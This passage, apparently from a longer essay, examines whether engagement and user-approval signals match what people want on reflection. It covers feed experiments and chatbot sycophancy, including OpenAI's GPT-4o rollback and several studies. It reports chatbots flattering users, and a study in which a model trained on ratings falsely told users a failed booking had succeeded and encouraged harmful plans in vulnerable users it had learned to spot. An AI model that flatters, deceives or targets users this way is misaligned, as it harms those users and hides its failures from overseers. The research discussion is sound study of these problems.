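These studies compare people's answers with their behaviour at one moment. Researchers can also change a feed for weeks and test whether use and welfare change together. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022) did this for hostile content. In the summer of 2022, 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube installed a browser extension that tracked their activity. For a randomly chosen group, it also hid any post or comment that a model predicted at least two in ten readers would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

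Jiménez Durán describes the results in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. Over six weeks, people with the filter spent about 9% less time a day on Facebook and saw and clicked on fewer adverts there. An index of engagement across all three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations, a small effect. Users made up for some of the lost time on other platforms, such as Reddit. The topics in their feeds stayed almost the same, so the filter hadn't simply removed politics or sport. Users' own posts also became less toxic, although the extension never hid anything they had written.

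Judged by engagement, the filter made Facebook worse for these users. To test that conclusion, the researchers ran a survey experiment that varied the toxicity of the posts shown to 4,120 people. People who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers also asked how much money people would want for a later task that involved reading similar posts, assuming that people demand more to do something unpleasant. The results on this measure were mixed, with some toxic posts lowering welfare.

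A post can draw more clicks and leave people worse off. But the mixed results don't show harm across the board, and the lost 9% may not all have been time people were better off without. The payment question has an advantage over a rating, because people who only pretend to dislike insults may ask for too much money and lose the job.

A larger intervention is hard to interpret for the same reason. In an experiment with 8 million users of a TikTok-like platform in India, Kalra (2025) replaced personalized recommendations with random posts for some users. Those users' exposure to toxic posts fell by 27% and their overall use by 35%. Random selection discards the cricket highlights someone loves along with the hateful posts, so we can't infer from the fall in use how much of the personalized feed people valued.

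### Three feeds on Bluesky

William Brady and ten colleagues at Northwestern University and the University of Chicago tested a gentler change on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build custom feeds. Their paper, *Redesigning Algorithms to Intervene on Social Norm Misperceptions During a National Election*, appeared in Nature in 2026. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, they randomly assigned 2,000 active users, all Democrats or Republicans, to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one, which they called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of extreme users and people who post very often. Users answered a weekly survey.

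The engagement feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. For political posts alone, Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports a post-election increase of 57.3%. People with the engagement feed also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party.

The diversified feed showed people less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. The university's two articles differ on why toxicity fell. Northwestern University describes the design as making toxic posts less likely and constructive dialogue more likely, while Kellogg Insight reports that the algorithm only reduced the visibility of accounts that engagement rankings amplify. The fall is unsurprising if the designers penalized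 toxic posts directly; otherwise, a small number of accounts must have been responsible for much of the toxicity.

The engagement feed didn't significantly change how often people posted, liked or shared, so the experiment found no sign that a calmer feed reduces activity on a platform. Brady takes this, together with the enjoyment result, as evidence against an inevitable trade-off. In the filter study, however, less toxicity meant less time on Facebook. The results may differ because posts and likes are rare compared with scrolling, so time can fall when they don't, or because the researchers' engagement ranking was only a model of the commercial ones. In a seven-week experiment on X in 2023, switching people from a chronological to an algorithmic feed did increase engagement (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*). Bluesky's users also lean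 left, and a feed they enjoyed after that election might not suit other people or calmer times.

### Where behaviour and values agree

Behaviour still has some value as evidence. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, articles matched to people's actual preferences did better than random ones on every measure, including whether people felt better off. A company that learned only what people actually want to read would therefore serve them better than one that learned nothing.

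Some kinds of engagement also match people's values better than others. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the feeds of 715 US users of X in the autumn of 2024. They used a language model to label how strongly posts expressed nineteen basic values, such as caring and tradition, and compared the results with how each person ranked those values. They measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are the same, -1 if one reverses the other and 0 if they are unrelated.

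Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that X's ranking promoted among those posts correlated slightly negatively with users' own values (-0.15). This negative correlation was mostly among Democrats (-0.23). For Republicans, the correlation was -0.04, and it was slightly positive in a preregistered replication.

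Users' behaviour mostly agreed with their values, even though the ranking, which learns from that behaviour, went against them. Among Democrats, the correlation was 0.41 for reposts and 0.25 for likes, and among Republicans it was 0.28 and 0.22. Replies were the exception, at -0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to posts that offend them, and that X, which gave replies far more weight than likes, then shows them more of these posts.

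If the researchers are right, part of the gap comes from how the platform weighs different signals, and X could reduce it without surveying users. This would support a modest version of premise 2, that carefully chosen behavioural data reflects people's values fairly closely. The evidence is still limited. Replies made up only 6.8% of 961 recorded actions by 149 people, or about 65 replies, and the researchers say that others still need to test the explanation with experiments. General values are also a rough guide to what someone wants in a feed, since a person who values caring most may use X to follow football.

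### Quick answers and considered ones

Most of these studies measured stated preferences that people formed in seconds. Participants in the Twitter audit answered a series of questions about each of about twenty tweets, and Milli and colleagues can't rule out that they got tired. Khambatta's participants answered by moving a slider, and Kim's by handing out coins. The weekly surveys on Bluesky gave people a longer experience to judge, but they measured enjoyment of the platform rather than whether people would choose the feed after thinking it over.

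People's considered judgements could differ from their quick answers, so surveys could make the gap look too small or too large. Ben might say that he wants more gossip and realize a month later that it puts him in a bad mood, in which case the surveys would understate the gap. The nurse says she should read but by Sunday is glad she watched her videos, so the surveys would show a gap even though her behaviour matched her considered judgement.

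Her case also shows how wanting to look good can affect the results. Personal finance tips are a more respectable choice than a paternity scandal, even on an anonymous form. This is probably less of a problem for the audit's political results, because participants kept attacks on their opponents in the feed built from their answers. People trying to appear fair-minded would be expected to remove them.

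The audit covers two weeks in February 2023, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. X has since replaced the ranking code and reduced the weight of a reply, and the toxic-content experiment ran on Facebook in 2022. The effect sizes may no longer hold on either platform, but there is still reason to expect some gap wherever a feed rewards reactions that people don't endorse.

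The experiments show a gap for certain kinds of content, especially hostile political posts and articles that people feel torn about. For a whole feed, the audit's average difference was close to zero (0.06 SD) and slightly favoured the ranking. That average could come from a feed that suits everyone fairly well, or from one that suits many people like Ana and serves a minority like Ben badly. To measure the gap that matters for premise 2, researchers would need to record what the same people did on the same feed, what they said about it at the time, and what they concluded weeks later with their own history in front of them. None of these experiments collected all three.

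## Does training chatbots on user approval create the same gap?

Chatbot developers seem better placed than feed designers to learn whether users are satisfied, because they can ask people what they think of a reply. A user who gets the right answer in one message and leaves can press thumbs-up, while someone who argues with a chatbot for an hour may dislike every reply. Approval distinguishes these two users, but time spent makes the second look happier.

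But users still rate a reply before they know how the advice turned out, and their ratings can reward flattery. They often can't check the reply either, since people mostly ask about things they don't know. The man who asked about opening a bicycle repair shop can't tell whether the encouraging reply is too optimistic about rents.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. It explained why in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, and in the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2.

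OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. As with X's ranking formula, the results depend heavily on how the signals are weighted. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

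Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, tracking their ratings, their side-by-side choices between replies, and their patterns of use. These users seemed to like the model. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

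The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model wasn't behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring an earlier version on Monday. In its first report, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

A larger A/B test would probably not have prevented this. The users who tried the model may really have preferred it, and if so, testing more of them would only have made OpenAI more confident. The expert testers applied a different standard. They knew OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. Their standard was closer to the role standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend than to a measure of what users want.

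For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than forty current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said the version OpenAI released, known internally as HH, had stood out in A/B testing because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. Approval and engagement therefore favoured the same model, so neither measure revealed the problem with the other.

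The investigation also suggests that the warning was clearer than OpenAI's account implies. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. The version OpenAI restored also had the problem, since the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic.

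GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A spokesperson said that OpenAI pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". PrefRec makes a similar assumption about short videos, and HH shows why it can fail.

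### What flattery does to the people who like it

Researchers have since tested whether people are worse off with the replies they prefer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often eleven models endorsed what users had done or planned to do, and found that overall they did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these writers had behaved badly, but on average the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

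In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. On a seven-point scale, people whose chatbot endorsed their actions felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated the chatbot's replies as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. In another experiment, telling people that a reply came from an AI system made them trust it less but didn't reduce its influence on their judgement.

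Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot for comparison, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The disapproving chatbot may therefore have caused some of the difference by making people more apologetic.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, did build a neutral version by having a second model remove validating language from the replies. In the first of their five studies, 228 people described a personal problem and rated what kinds of support they would want from an AI system or from someone close to them. They wanted understanding and reassurance much more from people close to them, and practical advice about equally from both. The next three studies compared the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one, and the table gives the differences in standard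 deviations.

| Study | Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (391 people, one conversation) | Chatbot gave emotional support | +0.54 |
| 2 | Chatbot gave validation and recognized strengths | +0.73 |
| 2 | Chatbot gave practical advice and new perspectives | +0.07 (not significant) |
| 3 (592 people, one conversation) | Expected effort to be understood by a friend, partner or relative | +0.18 |
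| 3 | Felt they had talked about the problem enough | +0.26 |
| 4 (1,364 people, three weeks) | Inclination to ask the chatbot rather than close friends and family | +0.19 |
| 4 | Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | -0.20 |
| 4 | Time spent with other people | -0.03 (not significant) |

In the fourth study, participants who had a chatbot talked to it twelve times about topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics on which uncritical agreement could do harm, so the effects may be smaller in ordinary use. Social satisfaction dropped only slightly, from 5.70 to 5.51 on a seven-point scale, and the researchers had registered that measure as exploratory. They found no difference in emotional well-being. In an additional study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in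 a conflict more than one with the neutral chatbot did, so flattery alone may not explain all of what Cheng and colleagues found.

In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three unlabelled chatbots (one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged their views) and chose the one they most wanted to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say that their choice was the easiest to talk to. The share who gave "most useful advice" as a reason did not differ significantly by which chatbot people chose. A reward model trained on these choices would still learn to reward flattery.

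### Training on simulated approval

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined what might happen if a developer trained a chatbot directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and used other language models to simulate users. In each round, the chatbot held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and the researchers trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

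Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell the user that it had booked the ticket, because the user couldn't see the error and gave a good rating. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence if the user wanted encouragement. This happened even though the training included no instruction to deceive anyone.

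At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore reduced the share of these "gameable" users in the therapy conversations to as little as 2%. The chatbot learned to recognize them from their background information and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving the others appropriate advice. A company could barely detect this from its average ratings, which might even improve a little because the 2% would be more satisfied.

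Adding safety training throughout did little to stop the behaviour, though the chatbot did better on safety tests. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

These results show that such training can produce targeting, but not how often it does. The researchers had asked for gameable users whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and real users may be harder to identify. Later work has continued to use simulated people. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies misalignment in language models that compete for audiences, and also points to growing evidence that training with simulated users holds promise. Simulation lets researchers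 look for these failures without exposing anyone to them, but it can't be used to measure how many real users would reward a chatbot for lying.

The GPT-4o update supports the prediction that user ratings can reward harmful agreement. OpenAI didn't report whether the model treated vulnerable users differently, so the update isn't evidence of targeting. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly fifty cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, but a chatbot that flattered everyone equally could also harm vulnerable users the most.

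### How flattery can survive when users prefer honesty

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system with too simple a model of its users could settle on flattery even if they approve of honest replies more often than flattering ones.

In their model, an AI system chooses between a flattering reply and an honest one. Users approve of the flattering reply with probability p_S and the honest one with probability p_H. The system doesn't know these probabilities, and it wrongly assumes that they add up to 1. If flattery earns approval 60% of the time, it concludes that honesty would earn it 40% of the time. It can't represent users who like both. Given plenty of feedback, its best estimate of the approval rate for flattery is

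θ\* = πp_S + (1 - π)(1 - p_H)

where π is the share of its replies that are flattering. It then flatters if θ\* is above 0.5 and is honest if θ\* is below 0.5.

Suppose users approve of flattery 60% of the time (p_S = 0.6) and honesty 80% of the time (p_H = 0.8). A system that always flatters has θ\* = 0.6, so it keeps flattering and never tries honesty, which would get more approval. A system that is always honest has θ\* = 1 - 0.8 = 0.2, so it stays honest. Both behaviours are stable, and the tipping point between them is at 75% flattery. A system that estimated the two approval rates separately would choose honesty.

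If users are hard to please, the system may never settle. With p_S = 0.3 and p_H = 0.4, a flattering system expects honesty to earn 70% and switches. It then gets 40% for honesty, infers that flattery would earn 60%, and switches back. Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only behaviour that can persist when

p_H > 0.5 > p_S

so users must approve of honesty more than half the time and of flattery less than half the time. For a system with a correct picture of its users, p_H > p_S is enough. Xu and colleagues report that behavioural experiments on six families of language models matched their predictions.

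How well this describes real training depends on the kind of feedback. If people compare a flattering reply with an honest one, the two replies' chances of winning add up to 1, so the system's assumption is correct and the trap disappears. Ratings of single replies, such as thumbs-up, don't have to add up to 1. A real reward model can also represent much more about users than one number.

The model's simplest case may matter more for premise 2. If users approve of flattery more than honesty, even a system with perfect information about them will flatter them. OpenAI's A/B test and the fifth study by Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this happens. Better learning from the same ratings would then make the chatbot more sycophantic.

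### Are users and developers correcting the problem?

Many users notice flattery and resent it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, dating from July to December 2025. Some users tested the chatbot by proposing bad business ideas, which it praised. Others compared its answers with those of rival chatbots, or instructed it to be more critical. About 9% of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy. The researchers found the material by searching for words related to flattery, so the 9% figure doesn't show how common the concern is among users generally.

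Developers have also responded, and chatbots now do very well on some older sycophancy tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports sycophancy rates at or near zero for recent models on one of these tests, though from few responses per model. The paper interprets this as a sign that the test has become too easy, not that sycophancy has disappeared.

Tests closer to ordinary conversation support that interpretation. *FIGS* (2026) evaluated eight current models in multi-turn conversations. Their sycophancy failure rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced the rate for every model, to 7.4% for Gemini and from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra. But it also made the models colder. The rate of failures for coldness rose from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini and from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Developers can therefore reduce sycophancy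 with a simple instruction, but this method also removes some of the warmth that users like.

Chatbots show little sign of becoming steadily less sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave more reasons for the user's view than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0. However, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* also found that chatbots made more sycophantic than any model on the market did not polarize people's choices. Sycophancy may do less harm in some kinds of decisions than in quarrels with friends.

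User approval may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training. Base models, which have learned from large amounts of text but not yet from human ratings, already had high rates on a test using mathematical and medical questions. On a test of social sycophancy, which includes validating the user's feelings, the base model had the lowest score in three model families. Later training therefore seems to add to some forms of sycophancy, while others seem to come at least partly from the initial training text, so removing thumbs-up data would not eliminate them.

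### Is choosing a flattering chatbot a mistake?

Someone who has just lost his job may want sympathy, even knowing that he isn't getting an impartial assessment. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often sought affirming replies for support. They argue that eliminating sycophancy entirely may be misguided. In the second study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people rated the practical advice from both chatbots about equally, so to them the sycophantic one offered extra comfort without worse advice. On Gul and Pesendorfer's view, it isn't an economist's job to call that choice an error.

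The choice is harder to defend if it depends on a false belief. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often described sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair". A person who wants an impartial opinion and picks a flatterer by mistake is like Yudkowsky's man who wants the diamond and picks the wrong box. Using Harsanyi's true preferences would correct this mistake without judging whether comfort is worth wanting. Users may also misjudge the advice itself. In a content analysis, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others.

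An informed user could still decide that feeling understood is worth a slight loss of satisfaction with his friends, but other people are affected too. If he has treated his brother badly and a chatbot persuades him that he owes no apology, his brother is also harmed, so the user's own preferences, however carefully considered, don't settle whether the chatbot should have said it.

Letting users choose a chatbot's personality, as OpenAI now does, deals with part of the problem. A person who selects "friendly" in advance has more control than one who unknowingly rewards flattery one reply at a time. But users can't tell from the label how often a friendly chatbot will endorse a bad plan. The participants in the fifth study knew even less, since they chose between unlabelled chatbots after three exchanges with each. Researchers could repeat the study with people who know which chatbot is instructed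 to agree with them, and ask them to choose again after acting on its advice. If most of them still wanted the agreeable chatbot, it would be hard to call their choice an error.

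## Will companies close the gap on their own?

OpenAI could easily run that study itself, since hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT. If Premise 3 is right, it eventually will, or it will find another way to learn what its users want on reflection, because people who regret using a product tend to stop. Companies would then close the gap even if no one outside them worked on it.

### Why regret can cost a company money

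Some changes to a feed lower engagement for a few weeks but raise it after a few months. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gives examples collected with the help of a workshop for staff from seven large platforms. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than among users who hadn't received the change. Facebook did the reverse, switching off some of its quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

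Neither company measured regret in these experiments, but it is a natural explanation for why people drift away from a feed full of clickbait. A company that wants to keep its users therefore has a reason to show them less content that they click on but dislike. It also needs to run longer tests, because a two-week test would have favoured the wrong version in both cases.

Subscriptions should strengthen the incentive to close the gap. An engineer who works on Netflix's recommender argued in an online discussion that Netflix has a financial reason to maximize subscriptions rather than viewing, so its recommendations ought to match what people want if that is what they pay for. An app funded by advertising earns a little more from every extra clip, but a subscriber who stays up until two watching something she regrets brings in no more money than one who goes to bed at eleven, and she may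 be more likely to cancel.

### What companies have built so far

Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, reviewed cases in which companies had changed their recommenders to serve values such as accuracy, diversity or well-being. They found a common method, which they call values engineering. Designers notice and name a problem, such as "clickbait", collect examples that people have labelled, and train a classifier to sort new items into the same categories. They then use the classifier to promote or demote items, to decide which changes to launch, or as an extra target in training.

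The method has worked for many problems, but Stray and colleagues object that it is reactive. Each round takes months or years, often starts after the problem is widespread, and can create a new problem that is harder to measure. For example, a company that starts optimizing for time spent instead of clicks may get less clickbait and more addiction. Designers are also most likely to notice problems that affect people like themselves, and nobody at the company is likely to name a category for clips that leave Ben irritable.

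Surveys are more flexible because users judge each item themselves. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using models that predict survey answers. YouTube, for example, asks a sample of viewers what they thought of a video, predicts how everyone else would have answered, and uses the predictions in its ranking. One of its surveys had answers running from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", because people rarely choose anything below the top two points on an ordinary five-point scale. But the predictions can be weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and people's actual answers, so its model explained only about 4% of the variation.

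Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a more recent system. Every day, Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers to rate how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. According to these ratings, only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's earlier rules identified as matches were correct, and the rules found 45.4% of the true matches. A model trained on the ratings raised these figures to 63.2% and 66.1%. Facebook now modestly boosts videos with high predicted ratings and moves those with low ones down the ranking. In an A/B test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

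This partly supports premise 3. Meta found that its engagement data were a poor measure of people's interests, paid to measure the difference, and gained from correcting it. But matching someone's interests is a modest standard, because Ben could truthfully rate the gossip clip five out of five on it.

Facebook has also checked whether a ranking change improved people's lives. In 2017 and 2018 it began to promote "meaningful social interactions", which Stray and colleagues describe as an explicit proxy for well-being. According to internal documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. But a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and those who had gone six months without it. If the two groups were equal in size, a survey that large would usually detect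 a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, so any average benefit was probably tiny. (The average could still hide a larger effect on a small group.)

So even a company that wanted to improve well-being would struggle to tell which of its many small changes had helped. Another internal document describes Facebook's measures of user sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Clicks and return visits change quickly enough to show a result in a two-week test, so they have an advantage in these decisions whatever the company's motives.

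### Letting users adjust the feed

User controls could spare companies some of this guesswork. Facebook added a "Not Interested" button to its short videos in October 2025, according to Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025). The button lets the man with the video app reject a referee clip, but he can't use it to ask for half an hour of football and nothing after ten. Participants in the 2024 workshop suggested that an assistant built on generative AI could take requests in a user's own words, but they doubted many people would write whole sentences to it. The assistant would also need to know enough about each video to act on the requests.

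People rarely use even the simple controls. On most of the workshop's platforms, only a few per cent of users used any control other than the follow button. The Netflix engineer's plausible explanation was that each app is a tiny part of someone's day and people don't want to work on improving it.

The rest are not necessarily satisfied. When Instagram let people hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did. When it hid the numbers by default and let people bring them back, 35% left them hidden. At least a third of users seem to have kept whichever setting was the default, and neither percentage shows what they would choose after thinking about it.

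Rare signals can still improve a feed for everyone. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When it trained a model to predict dislikes and added the predictions to its ranking, ratings of posts as "worth your time" rose 3.3% and inflammatory viral content fell 8–10%.

### When does coming back show that someone is better off?

Retention measures whether people keep choosing to use a product, for example by counting how many open it each day or month. It is a better guide than clicks to what people value on reflection, because they usually have some experience of the product when they decide whether to return. Suppose a man has used a video app for a month, could switch to another without losing anything, and decides every Sunday whether to keep it. If he keeps it, he probably finds it better than the alternatives.

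The fact that users keep coming back still doesn't show how much better off they are. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user kept coming back even after content that was harder to stop consuming had cut her benefit by three quarters.

Habit weakens the evidence further, as with Ben's bedtime visits. A subscriber may also keep paying without deciding to, since the payments continue every month until he cancels. And the nurse might keep a streaming service for one series she loves, so paying for it doesn't show whether she wants the next episode to start automatically at midnight.

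Network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it, can also keep people from leaving. Suppose Ben's football team arranges its matches on the app. With invented numbers, this is worth 3 to him and the feed makes him worse off by 2, so he gains 1 overall and stays. If a redesign makes the feed worse and he loses 2.5 from it instead, he still stays, and the retention figures don't change. Switching to a rival app with a pleasant feed worth 0.5 wouldn't make him better off, because his team isn't on it. If every rival's feed is similar to his current one, he has even less reason to leave.

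In other cases, people stop coming back because the product worked, which could happen with the brake-repair clip. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) acknowledges that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked".

### Who decides how much a survey counts?

A company could answer that it doesn't rely on retention, because its ranking includes people's survey answers. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels at which a company can pursue a measure, which is useful for examining this claim. The lowest level is the predictions in the ranking formula. The second is the measures used to decide whether to launch a change, usually after one or two weeks of testing. The third is the measures managers use to judge a team's work over six to twelve months, comparing users who received the team's changes with users who didn't. The highest is the goals of the whole company,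 such as revenue or daily users.

A survey can enter at the lowest level while retention controls the others. Suppose a company adds predicted answers to "Are you glad you watched this?" to its formula, tries several weights, and gets these invented results:

| Weight on the survey answer | Users who return within a month | Users glad of their month's viewing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.0% | 50% |
| 1 | 62.3% | 54% |
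| 2 | 62.4% | 57% |
| 3 | 62.1% | 60% |
| 4 | 61.4% | 62% |

If the company launches whichever version keeps the most users, it will choose a weight of 2. It can then truthfully announce that listening to users improved both satisfaction and retention. But more people would be glad of their viewing at a weight of 3 or 4. The company now uses the survey to pursue retention, but retention is still its goal, so it won't raise the weight past the point where it starts to lose users.

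The same selection can happen earlier, when researchers choose the question. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and six colleagues, all at Meta, compared three survey questions on a large video platform (2026). They asked some viewers whether a video was worth their time, some how well it matched their interests, and some how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". Each question received more than 58,000 answers across 18 countries.

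They then tested which answers helped predict whether someone would be back the next day. A model that used people's past and current activity predicted this correctly 78.0% of the time. Adding the question about returning raised this to 83.0%, while the other two questions made no significant difference. Bakhshi and colleagues therefore built the question about returning into the ranking system. In a fourteen-day test, sessions per user rose by about 0.03%, and people pressed "not interested" 2.6% less often.

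The question about returning is a sensible way to predict returns but a poor way to find out what people are glad of. The man could say the brake video was completely worth his time but that he was very unlikely to come back for more. Ben could say he was very likely to return for more gossip, because he knows his own habits. In both cases an honest forecast would push the ranking the wrong way. The researchers report that answers about returning correlated at 0.63 with answers about whether videos were worth people's time, so the two often agree. They acknowledge that their results don't establish any longer-run value to users.

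Companies sometimes put other considerations ahead of retention. Cunningham and colleagues list other reasons to care about quality, including pressure from advertisers, regulators and the press, and the ethical views of the people in charge. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to boost political posts. A company can decide to give up some growth, but premise 3 is about what commercial incentives will lead it to do, and here they lead it only to a weight of 2.

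### ChatGPT's stated goal and its growth targets

OpenAI seems well placed to profit from serving people's reflective preferences, since they pay for ChatGPT by subscription. In its August 2025 statement, the company says it cares about whether people leave having done what they came to do, instead of measuring success by time spent or clicks. It also promises reminders to take a break and better measures of long-term usefulness, not just of whether someone liked an answer in the moment. OpenAI was responding partly to the sycophantic GPT-4o update of that spring.

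However, the only measures the statement gives are daily, weekly and monthly return visits. It also expresses the hope that satisfied users will subscribe "for the long haul", but it gives no measure of whether people did what they came for. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI began tracking use this way in early 2023, when it hired an audience measurement company. The decision was controversial inside OpenAI, where people had previously judged systems by how impressive the research was.

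How often people use a product may be a poor measure of how much it benefits them. OpenAI and researchers at MIT recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused those outcomes. But a company that looked only at how often people came back would have counted the heaviest users among its most satisfied.

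Competition then made growth more urgent. The head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" when he shared the October 2025 growth targets with staff. In December, Altman declared a "code red". *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that he wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would also delay its advertising plans in order to improve ChatGPT.

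That looks like an example of premise 3, since the company delayed a source of revenue to improve its product. But part of Altman's plan was to make "better use of user signals", according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted in Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. Schechner and colleagues explain that GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to training on such signals, which ChatGPT collected by offering users side-by-side choices millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning. The method trained the model to produce what people pick, which may not be what helps them.

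OpenAI could use the same signals more carefully than it did in April 2025, and it now has tests for sycophancy. But users don't all want the same thing. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took account of people who missed GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that ChatGPT missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that subscriber losses remain a challenge.

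The commercial argument relies on pressure from departing subscribers. OpenAI can tell from cancellations that something is wrong, but not whether people left because the advice was bad, because a rival was better at coding or because the chatbot had stopped flattering them. OpenAI also didn't put off advertising for long. It began testing adverts in ChatGPT with US users in February 2026, and adverts give it a new reason to prefer longer conversations.

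### What lawsuits change

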